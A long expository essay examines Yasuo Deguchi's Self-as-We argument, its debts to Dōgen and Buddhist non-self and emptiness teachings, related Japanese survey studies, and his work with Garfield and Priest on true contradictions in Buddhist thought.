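# The Buddhist and Kyoto School sources of Yasuo Deguchi's Self-as-We philosophy

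## Deguchi's argument that the self is a "we"

Yasuo Deguchi is a professor of philosophy at Kyoto University. His university profile, *Yasuo Deguchi*, lists Kant, the philosophy of probability and statistics, the thirteenth-century Zen master Dōgen, and the Kyoto School among his fields. The Kyoto School is the group of Japanese philosophers around and after Nishida Kitarō (1870–1945) who combined Western philosophy with East Asian, largely Buddhist, thought.

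Deguchi argues that the self is a "WE" rather than an individual "I". The "WE" consists of everything an action requires, which can include other people, tools, air, gravity and AI systems. The individual "I" is one member of it. He calls this view Self-as-We and the shift from "I" to "WE" the WE-turn. He applies the WE-turn first to action and the self, and then to responsibility, rights, well-being and freedom.

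Deguchi sets out the argument in *The WE-turn of Action: Principles* (2025), which he wrote for a special issue of the journal *Open Philosophy* about his work. Until then he had published the view almost entirely in Japanese. He gave an earlier English version in his chapter "From Incapability to We-Turn" in Zwitter and Dome's *Meta-Science* (2023), which differs from the later one in a few important places.

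The Kyoto Institute of Philosophy, which Deguchi helps to lead, funded the 2025 statement. At least three of the replies in the same issue carry the same funding notice, though some of these criticize him sharply. When the Japanese telecommunications company NTT (2023) announced the institute's founding, the only members were NTT and Deguchi. He was its Director, and the philosophers Jay Garfield and Graham Priest, with whom he has written on contradiction in Buddhist thought, were Associate Directors. Congre's *The 1st Kyoto Conference 2025* (2026) lists him as co-chairperson alongside Jun Sawada, NTT's executive chairman. Deguchi declared no conflict of interest in the 2025 statement.

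The argument has four assumptions and two conclusions:

1. No individual can perform any somatic action alone.
2. The doer of a somatic action is the agent that is both necessary and sufficient for it.
3. A doer need not be conscious of acting.
4. Therefore the doer of a somatic action is a system of many agents, a "WE" that includes the "I".
5. The self is the doer of somatic action.
6. Therefore the self is "WE".

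### Why no one acts alone

Deguchi's first incapability thesis is that nobody can perform a somatic action alone. A somatic action is any action that a person does with the body. He supports the thesis with the example of riding a bicycle. The rider has to ride properly, but the ride fails unless many other conditions are all met. The tyres must hold and the chain must stay on. There must be roads and signals, and people who maintain them. Somebody must have invented the bicycle, others must have improved it, and an industry must make and sell it. The ride also needs oxygen, air pressure and gravity.

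Deguchi calls all of these things "agents" in a very thin sense. An agent may act on purpose, or it may simply have effects, as gravity does. The dead can be agents of a present ride, and so can people who would rather have prevented it. The agents must also fit together, since a good tyre is no use on a road that does not suit it. All the agents an action needs, and only those, work together to form what he calls a multi-agent system.

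In his Japanese lecture slides *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The Proper Relation between Humans and AI"), Deguchi concedes that he cannot prove the thesis from anything more basic and can only illustrate it. This is a minor weakness, because it is hard to think of a bodily action that needs nothing outside the person who does it. Even humming a tune takes air. The thesis is easy to accept because it leaves largely open who does the acting, which the next assumption addresses.

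### From what an action needs to who does it

Deguchi thinks it fairly obvious that the doer of an action must be both necessary and sufficient for it, and he illustrates the point with sumo. One wrestler is not sufficient for a bout, since "one person sumo" is a comic performance rather than the sport. Two wrestlers and a spectator are sufficient, but the spectator is not necessary. Only the pair of wrestlers is both necessary and sufficient, so the pair is the doer.

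By the same test, the rider is necessary for riding a bicycle but not sufficient. Only the whole multi-agent system is both, so the whole system rides the bicycle. In the 2023 chapter in Zwitter and Dome's volume, Deguchi concludes that each member of the system, including the rider, is only a "partial doer".

This is the weakest step in the argument, because the two examples rely on different standards of sufficiency. Two wrestlers are sufficient for a bout only if one takes the ring, the air and gravity for granted, which Deguchi refuses to do with such things when he discusses the cyclist. If they count, the two wrestlers are not sufficient either, and the doer of a sumo bout is a vast system that nobody would name when asked who is wrestling. If they do not count, the doer of the ride is the cyclist, or perhaps the cyclist and the bicycle. The sumo example is persuasive only if such things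 are left out, but the WE-turn requires counting them.

In the 2023 chapter, Deguchi avoids this mismatch by imagining an action for which only two agents are necessary. He says that the doer is clearly the two together. But this assumes that a necessary agent can share in doing the action, which is what a critic would deny about gravity. A match will not light without oxygen, yet we say that the person who struck it lit it. "No one acts alone" can mean that every action depends on things outside the actor, or that no action has a single doer. The bicycle example establishes the first claim but leaves the second open.

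Deguchi answers that people have dismissed everything but the "I" as a mere influence on the actor, when all the necessary agents are equal. But he means only that they are equally indispensable. He grants that their roles differ and that the cyclist's is central. A critic can accept all of this and reply that an agent's role, not its indispensability, determines whether it is the doer.

The test of necessity also gives odd results where help is redundant. If two friends steady a learner's bicycle and either could have kept it upright alone, neither is necessary, so neither belongs to the "WE", although both are helping. One could describe the action more finely, as this exact ride with these exact forces on the saddle. Both friends would then be necessary, but so would every gust of wind that changed the ride even slightly.

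A more modest reading of the step is that Deguchi is recommending a different way of counting doers. He offers "WE" as a guideline for living, and picking out one central contributor as "the" doer may itself be partly a convention. The bicycle example would not prove that the recommendation is good, but it could still be, depending on what changes for people who adopt it.

### A doer without a mind

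The multi-agent system has no mind, and doers are usually people who are aware of what they are doing. Deguchi therefore has to assume that a doer can lie outside consciousness, a position he calls doer-externalism. He admits that he probably cannot persuade anyone who takes the opposite as an axiom. He tries instead to calm two fears.

One objection is that calling a mindless system a doer implicitly attributes some mind to it, as animism does in holding that spirits live in stones and old tools. Deguchi answers by citing the American computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 that a partnership of human brains and computers "will think as no human brain has ever thought". Licklider treated the partnership as the thinker without supposing that it was conscious. Deguchi likewise rules out attributing even rudimentary consciousness to the "WE". The precedent answers the objection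 by showing that a person can talk this way without believing in spirits, though, as Deguchi says, it does not show that Licklider was right.

The other worry is that anything with effects would count as a doer, so that a typhoon would perform the action of storming. Deguchi avoids this by counting a non-conscious system as a doer only if it necessarily includes a conscious being, in particular a human. This rules out typhoons but admits a "WE", which always includes an "I". The restriction works, but his only reason for it is that it prevents this unwelcome result. It also gives the conscious member a special status that the description of agents as equal and necessary had seemed to remove.

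The system includes an "I", so its pronoun must be in the first person. "We" fits better than "I" because the system joins many things into one. Deguchi calls a multi-agent system without an "I" a "THEY".

### From the doer to the self

To conclude that the self is a "WE", Deguchi adds one more assumption, taken from cognitive science, that the self is the doer of somatic action. In the 2023 chapter he credits the psychologist Ulric Neisser with the idea of the self as an embodied actor, and he lists rival answers, including that there is no self and that the self is the subject of consciousness. He mostly chooses among these answers rather than arguing for one. Someone who thinks a self must be conscious could therefore accept every earlier step and reject this one, since by Deguchi's own account the "WE" is conscious of nothing. Deguchi accepts that this self is not conscious. He calls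 it a "silent self" and compares it to an organ like the liver, which deeply affects a person who never notices it.

He writes the result as a formula:

I ∈ WE = Self

Deguchi uses the set-theory sign ∈, which means "is a member of", to relate the "I" to the "WE". He contrasts this with Hegel's position in the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, which he writes as I = WE = Self. If the three were identical, whatever is true of one would be true of the others. Deguchi argues that they are not identical, because the "I" feels pain and knows that it is acting, while the "WE" does neither. A person who becomes aware of the "WE" is therefore aware of herself as a member of a self, and no longer as the self.

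The formula also covers thinking and deciding, which Deguchi counts as somatic actions because they cannot happen without bodily processes. In the 2023 chapter he starts from the effects of brain lesions, alcohol and posture on the mind, and assumes that what holds in many cases holds necessarily in all. So Descartes's *cogito*, "I think", becomes *cogitamus*, "we think". The "I" keeps two privileges. It is the only member of the "we" that is always aware of taking part in the thinking as it happens, and it always takes part in making the final decision, though not always alone.

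Critics have charged that "WE" absorbs the individual. Deguchi denies that the "I" disappears. He rejects only the "naked I", a self-sufficient individual who would remain if every relation to others were stripped away. He thinks that nothing would remain. "WE" also depends on the "I", since without one the system would be a "THEY". He takes comfort in this, arguing that people are irreplaceable to "WE" because they cannot act alone, and so no failure of ability can make them dispensable. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a "WE" needs an "I" partly by Deguchi's definition, and if being necessary is enough to make something indispensable, the bicycle is indispensable too.

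Deguchi's account of the "I" has four layers. The first is the smaller system that carries out the rider's own share of the ride. It includes nerves, muscles and bones, but also oxygen and the rider's ancestors, so the "I" is already plural and no one can draw its boundary. The second layer is the "I" of a single moment of consciousness. He models it on pain, which evolved as an alarm and presents the body as one thing, sharply distinct from its surroundings. That impression hides the plurality underneath, and he calls it a "natural illusion", useful for survival and impossible to avoid. The third layer is the sense of being the same "I" from one moment to another. He treats it as separate because people with depersonalization-derealization disorder, as he reads it, still feel an "I" but lose its coherence. The fourth layer is the hero of the story that a person tells about her life, a fiction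 that is partly natural and partly social. Deguchi allows that other accounts of the "I" would fit the WE-turn as well.

### AI as a member of "WE"

A bicycle belongs to "WE" because riding requires it, and an AI system belongs to "WE" whenever an action requires it. Membership does not require a mind, so Deguchi's case for including AI does not rest on animism. In the slides on humans and AI, he explicitly separates the WE-turn from animist views, though he allows that artificial beings might one day count as conscious.

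Deguchi moves from membership to a proposal about how to treat AI. In the same slides he rejects a "master–slave model", in which AI exists only to serve human interests, in favour of a "fellowship model", in which neither side serves the other one-sidedly and humans keep a final say in decisions, though not the only say. The proposal is milder in practice than the word "fellow" suggests. Hitachi's *"We" Society of Humans and AI* reports that Deguchi told a symposium in January 2024 that human benefits should still take precedence over those of today's AI. He said much the same about the bicycle. Its interests may come second, but we must not treat it as a slave. A reader who finds that hard to accept has reason to doubt that being necessary for an action is enough to earn this kind of consideration.

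### Metaphysical minimalism and the missing sources

Deguchi takes no position on what kind of thing a "WE" is. It might be an abstract entity, a whole made of its members as parts, or only a useful device for explaining actions. He is equally neutral about whether agents really exist. Under this policy, which he calls metaphysical minimalism, he commits himself to as little as possible about what ultimately exists, so that people with very different metaphysical views can all adopt the WE-turn. This is a change from the 2023 chapter, where he said that the system is an abstract entity and has causal power, as an ecosystem does.

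He does not keep to the policy throughout. In the 2025 statement he also holds that a multi-agent system has a definite boundary in reality, although nobody can find it. That is a fairly strong claim about what exists, and calling the "naked I" an illusion is another. If "WE" may be only an explanatory device, it is unclear why the "naked I" could not be one too, and for some purposes a better one.

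The bibliography of the 2025 statement has seven entries: a companion paper by Deguchi himself, works by Hegel, Heidegger and Kierkegaard, a book on Kierkegaard, and works by Licklider and Neisser. It includes no Buddhist text and nothing by a Kyoto School philosopher. Minimalism helps to explain this odd absence, because a premise such as emptiness, the Mahayana Buddhist teaching that nothing has a nature of its own, would be the kind of commitment Deguchi wants to avoid.

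Yet elsewhere Deguchi presents the view as a renewal of East Asian thought. In *Self as We and Its Implications for Our Ways of Life* (2018), he described it as a thought experiment aimed at "redefining and reviving" an East Asian "holistic self", which he traced in part to the Buddhist idea of the true self. In *人〈わたし〉と人格をもったAI〈e-ひと〉が共生する〈WE社会〉へ* ("Toward a WE-Society Where Humans and AI with Personhood Live Together", 2024), he called his incapability theses a modern version of an East Asian tradition of the "holy fool". The 2023 chapter cites a Buddhist sutra and the Daoist *Zhuangzi*, but only to show that there are ideas of freedom other than autonomy. None of the assumptions that lead to "the self is WE" comes from these texts, so a reader who rejects Buddhism and Daoism can still accept the argument. The sources may instead help explain how Deguchi came to his starting points and what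 he hopes to revive.

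## Buddhist and Daoist ideas in Self-as-We

Deguchi most clearly traces Self-as-We to Dōgen, who founded the Sōtō school of Zen in Japan. From 2016 to 2019 Deguchi led a research project on Dōgen and the thinkers around him. In the project's final report, *道元の思想圏* ("Dōgen's Sphere of Thought"), he wrote that Dōgen's account of the self had inspired Self-as-We, and that Self-as-We formulates a view he inherited from Dōgen. Kyoto University's *International Research Project on Self*, which Deguchi also led, was inspired by the "East Asian traditional view on true self". Buddhism is best known for teaching that there is no self, so a Buddhist source for a theory of the self needs explaining.

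### Non-self, dependent origination and emptiness

Non-self is the teaching that nobody can find a lasting, independent self in a person. In the *Discourse on the Characteristic of Non-self*, which Buddhist tradition counts as the Buddha's second sermon, the Buddha divides a person into the body, feelings, perceptions, habits of will, and consciousness, and argues that none of these is a self. If my body were my self, I could decide how it should be, yet it falls ill against my will. All five also change, and his listeners agree, when he asks them, that it makes no sense to say "this is my self" of something that changes and brings suffering.

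The best-known illustration comes from *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue from roughly two thousand years ago. Milinda is the Greek king Menander, who ruled in north-west India in the second century BCE. The monk Nāgasena tells him that "Nāgasena" is only a name and that no person corresponds to it. The king finds this absurd and asks who, then, wears the robes and practises meditation, and whether killing Nāgasena would not be murder. He asks whether Nāgasena is the monk's hair, teeth, feelings or consciousness, all of these together, or something besides them. Nāgasena says no each time.

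Nāgasena then asks how the king travelled, and the king says he came by chariot. Nāgasena asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle, the wheels or the yoke, whether it is all the parts together, and whether it is something apart from them. This time the king answers no to each question, and Nāgasena accuses him of lying about having come by chariot. The king protests that people use the word "chariot" in dependence on the pole, axle, wheels and other parts. Nāgasena replies that the king has understood, and that the name "Nāgasena" works in the same way. It is a convenient way to refer to a body and a mind, not to any further thing.

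Dependent origination is the teaching that things arise only in dependence on causes and conditions. In the early discourses the Buddha states it as a general principle (when this exists, that comes to be; when this ceases, that ceases) and applies it mostly to suffering. In a chain of twelve links, ignorance leads by stages to craving, craving to clinging, and clinging to rebirth, ageing and death. The chain has a practical use, because removing ignorance and craving also stops whatever depends on them.

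The Indian philosopher Nāgārjuna, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, argued more generally in his *Fundamental Verses on the Middle Way* that whatever arises dependently is empty, or without a nature of its own. Since everything arises dependently, everything is empty, including the parts of the chariot. An opponent objects that if everything is empty, there is no suffering and no path out of it. Nāgārjuna answers that only empty things can change, so suffering with a fixed nature of its own could never end.

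### From non-self to a true self

Some Mahayana texts nevertheless speak of a self in positive terms. They teach that all sentient beings have Buddha-nature, or *tathāgatagarbha* ("womb of the Buddha"), a capacity for awakening that ignorance hides. In the *Mahāparinirvāṇa Sūtra*, the Buddha says that ordinary people mistakenly see a self where there is none, but he also describes a true self and connects it with Buddha-nature.

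These ideas became important in Chinese Buddhism. The *Awakening of Faith in the Mahayana*, which most likely took its present form in sixth-century China, describes one mind that is both unchanging reality and the everyday mind that arises and ceases. Zen teachers told students to look for their "original face", and the ninth-century master Linji spoke of a "true person of no rank". These teachings need not imply a soul, since on a common reading the true self is what a person finds on seeing through the separate ego. But the idea of a pure mind hidden by ignorance is close enough to that of a soul that Buddhists still argue about whether it is compatible with non-self.

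Dōgen wrote that to study the Buddha's way is to study the self, and that to study the self is to forget it. In *Dōgen on Time and the Self* (2020), Shinya Moriyama and Takeshi Sakon read him as rejecting the self as an independent subject while accepting a "SELF" that is equal to "the myriad things". Moriyama and Sakon were both members of Deguchi's project.

Deguchi defends a reading of this kind in "Self-as-Anything", a three-part study of self, world and others in Dōgen that the journal *Shisō* published in 2023. It followed a shorter article on self and world, also titled *Self-as-Anything* (2022). According to Rein Raud's *Selfhood and Individuality in Dōgen's Thought* (2024), Deguchi places Dōgen in the *tathāgatagarbha* tradition in the first part of the 2023 study and traces Dōgen's true self to the *Awakening of Faith* in particular. Raud, who also edited the *Open Philosophy* issue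 on Deguchi's work, thinks Deguchi is mistaken.

Raud accepts that Dōgen probably knew the *Awakening of Faith*, but the expression "true I" never occurs in that text. "True mind" occurs three times, though "mind" does not mean "self". In Dōgen's main work, the *Shōbōgenzō*, Raud finds "true I" only once, in a passage where Dōgen attacks belief in such a self as a heresy. Scholars who find a true self in Dōgen also have to read the word *jiko* as the deluded self in some passages and the true self in others, deciding case by case. Raud translates *jiko* as "individual" or "particularity" throughout. On his reading, Dōgen's world consists of changing, interdependent individuals, with no single self that contains them.

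The missing expression is weak evidence, since a writer can hold a view without using its usual name. Dōgen's attack on the heresy is stronger evidence, but it targets an unchanging soul that outlives the body, which a defender of the true self can also reject. If Raud is right, Deguchi inherited less from Dōgen than he believes. Self-as-We might still be closer to Dōgen's view as Raud reads it than to the idea of a cosmic self, because the members of a "WE" remain distinct individuals.

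### What remains of the holistic self

In his 2018 talk, Deguchi calls the Buddhist true self a key topic for Nishida and other Kyoto School philosophers. He bases his "holistic self" partly on this true self and describes it as one with the universe, embodied and non-dual, meaning that it goes beyond oppositions such as self and other. In the report on the Dōgen project, he ascribes almost exactly these features to Dōgen's self. The talk's "East Asian" self is therefore largely Dōgen's self as Deguchi reads him. His lecture titles also suggest this link, since he spoke on Dōgen in 2017 under the title "Self as Anyone" and by August 2018 was using "Self as We: Toward a Revival of East Asian Holistic Self".

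Only some of these features remain in the WE-turn. Embodiment remains, since the self is the doer of bodily action. Oneness with the universe is reduced to membership in a system that contains only what an action needs. In 2018 Deguchi still said that the boundary of this system is "not completely closed", because there is always a more remote member beyond any remote one. Non-duality is preserved least, because in the formula I ∈ WE = Self, the "I" belongs to the self without being identical to it, which is the sort of distinction that a non-dual view is supposed to overcome.

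Deguchi's method helps explain the change. In the project report, he describes "analytic Asian philosophy" as reconstructing Asian ideas in contemporary terms and defending them by today's standards of argument. If a reconstruction succeeds, it no longer depends on the authority of the original texts, which is probably another reason his 2025 statement cites no Buddhist work.

### Entrusting

In 2018 Deguchi reached the "WE" through the idea of entrusting, without using his later test of what is necessary and sufficient for an action. A cyclist, for example, has to entrust parts of the ride to her body and bicycle. If she thinks of the self as "I", she remains the independent agent of her own part of it, which can bring "a sense of inexorable solitude". If she thinks of the self as "WE", the whole system entrusts the ride to its members, including her.

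Deguchi developed this idea with researchers at NTT. *「われわれとしての自己」を評価する* ("Evaluating the 'Self as We'"; Watanabe, Murata and colleagues, 2020) defines entrusting as voluntarily giving up a power and letting another exercise it, without a full guarantee that the other will do what one expects. All the agents in the system share in the action, so the self differs from the others in that it does the entrusting. A person who notices the system that supports her can come to see the system as entrusting, and herself as one of the agents it entrusts. She then replaces "I do X" with "I am entrusted to do X by us". She is active in doing X and passive in being entrusted with it. *Measuring individual differences of Self-as-We* (Murata, Watanabe and colleagues) calls this combination "auto-heteronomy". Watanabe and colleagues expect this outlook to soften hierarchies, because a manager and a junior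 employee have both been entrusted with their roles.

Dōgen expresses a similar idea in a short chapter on birth and death, where he tells the reader to let go of body and mind and throw them into the house of the Buddha, so that action comes from the Buddha. Watanabe and colleagues say their view builds on the East Asian tradition of the true self, but they cite no text from it, so the connection to Dōgen is only a resemblance.

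Giving something up voluntarily requires a mind, and Deguchi now insists that a "WE" has none. This is a problem for the idea of entrusting, though his later argument avoids it. Watanabe and colleagues anticipate the objection by arguing that entrusting need not be psychological, since the law also recognises it, but a legal trust still needs people to set it up.

The same researchers turned Self-as-We into a questionnaire, with some items about teamwork and others about broader feelings, such as belonging to the same world as the nature around one. In 2020 they analysed answers from 516 people. Murata and colleagues then revised the teamwork items and tried them on 1,082 Japanese respondents. Scores were higher among people who worked with others toward a goal, and among those who felt more united with their team. The final version leaves out three items, including one about accepting teammates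 whose motives differ from the team's, because they did not form a reliable scale. A high score therefore shows that someone identifies with a team, possibly a rather conformist one, but it is not evidence that the self is a "WE". Neither survey compared cultures to test whether the attitude is especially East Asian.

### The chariot and the bicycle

Deguchi's bicycle example resembles Milinda's chariot, though his 2025 statement does not mention the chariot. Both Nāgasena and Deguchi take something that looks single and list what it involves. The items listed for the chariot are its parts, while Deguchi's list includes roads, gravity and dead inventors, which are conditions of a ride. In this respect the bicycle is closer to dependent origination. The rider is a nearer counterpart to the chariot, since Deguchi holds that even the "I" has many parts.

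Nāgasena lists the parts of a person to show that there is no self among them or besides them, whereas Deguchi lists the conditions of an action to find a larger self. The fifth-century Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa wrote in *The Path of Purification* that there are deeds but no doer. Deguchi keeps the doer but changes who it is. Enlarging the self would not by itself satisfy early Buddhists. In the *Discourse on the Simile of the Snake*, the Buddha tells his followers to give up the belief that the self is the same as the world and will last for ever.

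Still, the conflict is smaller than it looks, because the Buddha rejects a self that is lasting and independent, and a "WE" is neither. It depends on its members, and Deguchi says that instances of "WE" are "constantly appearing and disappearing one after another". How far he agrees with Nāgasena depends on whether a "WE" is only a useful device, which his metaphysical minimalism leaves open. If it is, the word "WE" works like the word "chariot". If it is anything more, the king's questions apply again, and Deguchi would have to say whether it is the rider, the road, everything together, or something else. Either way, a practical disagreement would remain, because Buddhists worry that people cling to whatever they call a self, and people can cling to a group at least as fiercely as to themselves.

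Dependent origination is also much broader than the first incapability thesis. For Nāgārjuna, everything depends on conditions, including the rider, the road and any "WE" they form, whereas Deguchi's thesis concerns only actions and their parts. Someone who believes in an immortal soul could accept the thesis, provided that the soul needs a body and air to ride. The thesis therefore does not imply dependent origination. But if everything depends on conditions, every action does too, and a Buddhist who accepts emptiness is already committed to Deguchi's first assumption.

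She does not derive Deguchi's next claim, that the doer is whatever is both necessary and sufficient for the action, from Nāgārjuna. Nāgārjuna argues that an agent and an action are what they are only in relation to each other, so he would have no reason to look for the one true doer, whether "I" or "WE".

The two also differ in their aims. The Buddha taught non-self to end suffering. He held that people suffer because they crave things and cling to them as "me" and "mine", and that they cling less when they see that there is no such self. In 2018 Deguchi offered the "WE" as a way to heal "existential solitude". He said the shift from "I" to "WE" was essential "not for the sake of factual accuracy, but from an ethical standpoint". By 2025 he was making the stronger claim that the "solitary actor" is "a contradiction in terms", because a "WE" surrounds even a person who has no friends or family.

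This offers little comfort to most lonely people, who miss being known and cared about, because gravity cannot know or care about anyone. The remedy seems better suited to someone who feels that everything depends on her, since it gives her a good reason to think that it never did.

Dōgen might also have doubted Deguchi's suggestion in the talk that we "just try to switch" our view of the self. In a passage that Raud translates, a questioner proposes that anyone who knows the mind itself is the Buddha does not need to meditate. Dōgen answers that if this understanding were enough, the Buddha would hardly have bothered to teach. Deguchi describes a change of outlook but no practice comparable to meditation that would make it last.

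### Two Asian ideas of freedom

In the 2023 chapter *From Incapability to We-Turn*, Deguchi compares a Buddhist and a Daoist idea of freedom with autonomy. He treats freedom in general as release from a bad constraint on action. For autonomy, the constraint is that someone or something else determines what I do.

The Buddhist alternative takes its name from *ishvara*, a Sanskrit word for a master or god. Deguchi finds it in a list of eight powers of the Buddha's "great self" in the *Mahāparinirvāṇa Sūtra*, which also contains the idea of a true self. One of these powers is to make a single body appear as many. In this view, the constraint is limited ability, and a Buddha is free because his ability has no limits. Deguchi does not adopt this ideal, which is an odd one for him to cite because he bases his philosophy on what humans can never do.

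Deguchi takes "saunter" freedom from the words for play and sauntering in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic whose oldest parts date from around the fourth century BCE. The constraint here is government by rules, and a free person acts flexibly and spontaneously. One of the book's best-known stories, which Deguchi does not discuss, illustrates the idea. A cook carves an ox with such skill that he no longer thinks about technique, and his blade plays freely in the gaps between the joints.

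Deguchi then adds his own kind of freedom, which belongs to the "WE". He starts from a position he calls neo-Romanticism, which defines goodness, well-being and freedom as identical, so whatever makes a "WE" good also makes it free. His example of a bad "WE" is a totalitarian society like the one in George Orwell's *1984*. It is "hard" because it both treats outsiders as enemies and forces its own members to conform. A good "WE" is soft. "Softening freedom" means that a "WE" makes itself less totalitarian, and that the "I" contributes to this.

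This addresses the worry about clinging to a group, because Deguchi does not assume that a "WE" is good, and he gives its members a reason to keep it open. He applies the same standard to technology. Even an artefact that protects its users' autonomy is good only if it also softens the "WE" that includes it and its users.

The two Asian ideas contribute fairly little beyond allowing for another kind of freedom. The content of softening freedom comes from opposition to totalitarianism and from a thesis Deguchi adapts from European Romanticism. It even fits awkwardly with the *Zhuangzi*, because Deguchi judges an action by its result, purpose or intention, whereas sauntering in the *Zhuangzi* has no goal.

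Strangely, the definition also seems to count some coerced actions as free. If an official opens a closed border because someone is holding a gun to her head, her action seems to meet Deguchi's standard because it makes the "WE" less exclusive. He could answer that the threat is itself oppressive, but then he would be considering how her action began, which he says does not matter.

### Things, processes and the "I"

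Commentators have traced parts of Self-as-We to Dōgen and to Tiantai, a Chinese Buddhist school. Some critics think Deguchi should have taken more from this heritage. Buddhist thinkers generally describe a person as a process, while Deguchi stays neutral between a world of lasting things and a world of processes. The critics object that this neutrality weakens his account of the "I". He sometimes writes as though a finished "I" joined a "WE", which is close to the "naked I" that he rejects. He also describes the four layers of the "I" as if time had stopped. A cyclist's sense of balance, for instance, comes from many earlier rides and from the parent who once ran alongside her. They still affect how she takes a bend, but a description of the present moment leaves them out.

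Deguchi's minimalism partly answers this. Because he doesn't commit to processes, his view remains open to readers who believe in lasting things, and process philosophers can still supply their own model of the "I". He also takes some account of time, since three of the four layers extend beyond the present moment.

But minimalism does not explain why Deguchi says so little about learning and memory. Accepting that people learn does not require believing that everything is a process, since someone who believes in lasting things can say that the same rider acquired a skill. Deguchi could stay neutral and still describe how earlier instances of "WE" shaped the present "I", which would strengthen his case against the "naked I".

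## Contradiction in East Asian thought: the work with Garfield and Priest

Since 2008, Deguchi, Jay Garfield and Graham Priest have argued that some Buddhist thinkers were committed to contradictions and that some of these contradictions are true. Garfield translated Nāgārjuna's *Fundamental Verses* into English. Priest, a logician, is the best-known defender of dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. A dialetheist still rejects most contradictions and needs a reason to accept any particular one.

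### A logic for contradictions

In standard logic a contradiction implies every other statement, a rule logicians call explosion. Suppose that it is raining and also not raining. Since it is raining, either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese. A dialetheist who accepted explosion would therefore have to believe every statement.

Priest rejects the last step. Shores (2018), summarizing his system, explains that a statement can be true, false, or both, and that an inference is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are true, even if the premises are also false. If "it is raining" is both true and false, its truth is enough to make "it is raining or the moon is cheese" true despite its falsity, so it does not follow that the moon is cheese. Logicians call a logic without explosion paraconsistent.

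In *Those Concepts Proliferate Everywhere…* (2013), a reply to a critic, Deguchi, Garfield and Priest point out that nobody in the West stated explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies everything, until about the twelfth century. They find no evidence that anyone in the Buddhist canon accepted it. Interpreters therefore need not make Nāgārjuna consistent to save his philosophy from collapse. He may still have wanted to be consistent, since a person can dislike contradictions without accepting explosion.

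### Describing what cannot be described

The contradiction that matters most in this work concerns ultimate reality. Mahayana Buddhists distinguish two truths. Conventional truth covers ordinary statements, such as that the king came by chariot, and ultimate truth is how things are when nobody imposes concepts on them. The contradiction arises in four steps:

1. Words describe things by applying concepts to them.
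2. No concept applies to ultimate reality.
3. Therefore nobody can describe ultimate reality.
4. But steps 2 and 3 describe it, as something to which no concept applies.

So ultimate reality both can and cannot be described. Deguchi, Garfield and Priest call this the paradox of expressibility. Priest told the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that philosophers run into this paradox because they give reasons why something is beyond words, and giving reasons requires concepts. Keeping silent would avoid the paradox. But in the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra*, a Mahayana text famous for its hero's silence, a goddess scolds a monk for refusing to speak about liberation.

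One can avoid the contradiction by taking "indescribable" to mean only that words cannot capture what ultimate reality is like in itself, just as I can call someone "the man I know nothing else about" without knowing what he is like. But this reading gives up the claim that nothing at all can be said about ultimate reality.

Nāgārjuna's doctrine of emptiness seems to produce a second contradiction. If everything necessarily lacks a nature of its own, then lacking a nature seems to be the nature of everything. Deguchi, Garfield and Priest find almost the same wording in an early Mahayana sutra, which teaches that all phenomena have one nature, namely no nature.

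### The 2008 paper and its critics

Their first joint paper, *The Way of the Dialetheist* (2008), argues that some contradictions in Buddhist texts are true. Many are not, because a contradiction may be a figure of speech, a device for loosening a pupil's attachments, or part of an opponent's position that the writer is about to refute. It may also disappear once the reader distinguishes two senses, as when something exists conventionally but not ultimately. The interesting cases are those that a writer accepts as literally true without intending two different senses.

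Five years later, the journal *Philosophy East and West* published a special issue, *Buddhism and Contradiction* (2013), in which six scholars commented on the paper and Deguchi, Garfield and Priest replied to each of them. Koji Tanaka, the philosopher who edited the issue, disputed their reading of Dōgen. In a chapter on birth and death, Dōgen writes that birth-and-death is itself nirvana and then, in the translation they use, that "there is nothing such as birth and death to be avoided." Tanaka thinks Dōgen is only advising readers not to avoid it. In *A Mountain by Any Other Name…*, the three reply that the Japanese grammar shows Dōgen is denying that something exists, not telling readers how to behave.

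They may be right about the grammar, but their translation does not entail a contradiction. "There is nothing to be avoided" can be true because birth-and-death exists and is not something to avoid. They have a better case in another passage. There Dōgen writes that there is delusion and awakening as all things are the Buddha's teaching, and that there is neither as all things are without an abiding self. Tanaka reads "as" to mean "when", which would make the statements about different occasions. They answer that for Dōgen both conditions always hold. A reader could still treat the two clauses as different ways of looking at the same things, although they argue that both have the same status.

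Mark Siderits, a specialist in Indian Buddhist philosophy, agrees with Deguchi, Garfield and Priest that the ultimate nature of things is to have no ultimate nature, but he denies that this is a contradiction. On his reading, Nāgārjuna shows that his opponents' belief in intrinsic natures leads to contradiction, and then gives up the search for a final theory of everything. In *Does a Table Have Buddha-Nature?*, they reply that Nāgārjuna does assert that everything is empty. If Siderits merely adds that there is no ultimate truth, he accepts half of the paradox without removing the other half.

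In the same reply, Deguchi and colleagues concede that neither Nāgārjuna nor his commentator Candrakīrti expressly endorsed a contradiction. The two are committed to each half of one, and their modern interpreters put the halves together. Deguchi and colleagues also acknowledge using later techniques to bring out ideas that the original writers may barely have noticed. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it weakens the historical claim. Candrakīrti compares people who treat emptiness as a thing to a customer who hears that a shop has nothing to sell and asks to buy some of that nothing. He seems to be warning readers against the very step that would turn emptiness into a nature.

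### Two attempts to limit the contradiction

Constance Kassor defends a consistent reading of Nāgārjuna with the help of Gorampa Sonam Senge, a fifteenth-century Tibetan philosopher. Gorampa distinguishes the actual ultimate, which is beyond words and thought, from the "nominal ultimate", a conceptual approximation of it. When people talk about the ultimate, they are talking about the approximation, which can be described, so there seems to be no paradox.

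Deguchi and colleagues apply this distinction to Gorampa's statement that the ultimate is beyond concepts. If he is talking about the nominal ultimate, his statement is false, because concepts do apply to it. If he is talking about the actual ultimate, he is applying concepts to something he says is beyond them. They see the same difficulty in Kant, who held that we cannot apply our concepts to things as they are in themselves but had to use concepts to say so.

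Kassor also suggests that Gorampa asserts nothing. Indian philosophers recognised four possibilities for any claim: true, false, both or neither. Gorampa denies all four about the ultimate, and someone who only makes denials has not asserted both sides of a contradiction. But Gorampa also explains his denials by saying that the ultimate is free of concepts. This reply works against a philosopher who wants to defend that explanation, but not against a meditator who simply stops talking.

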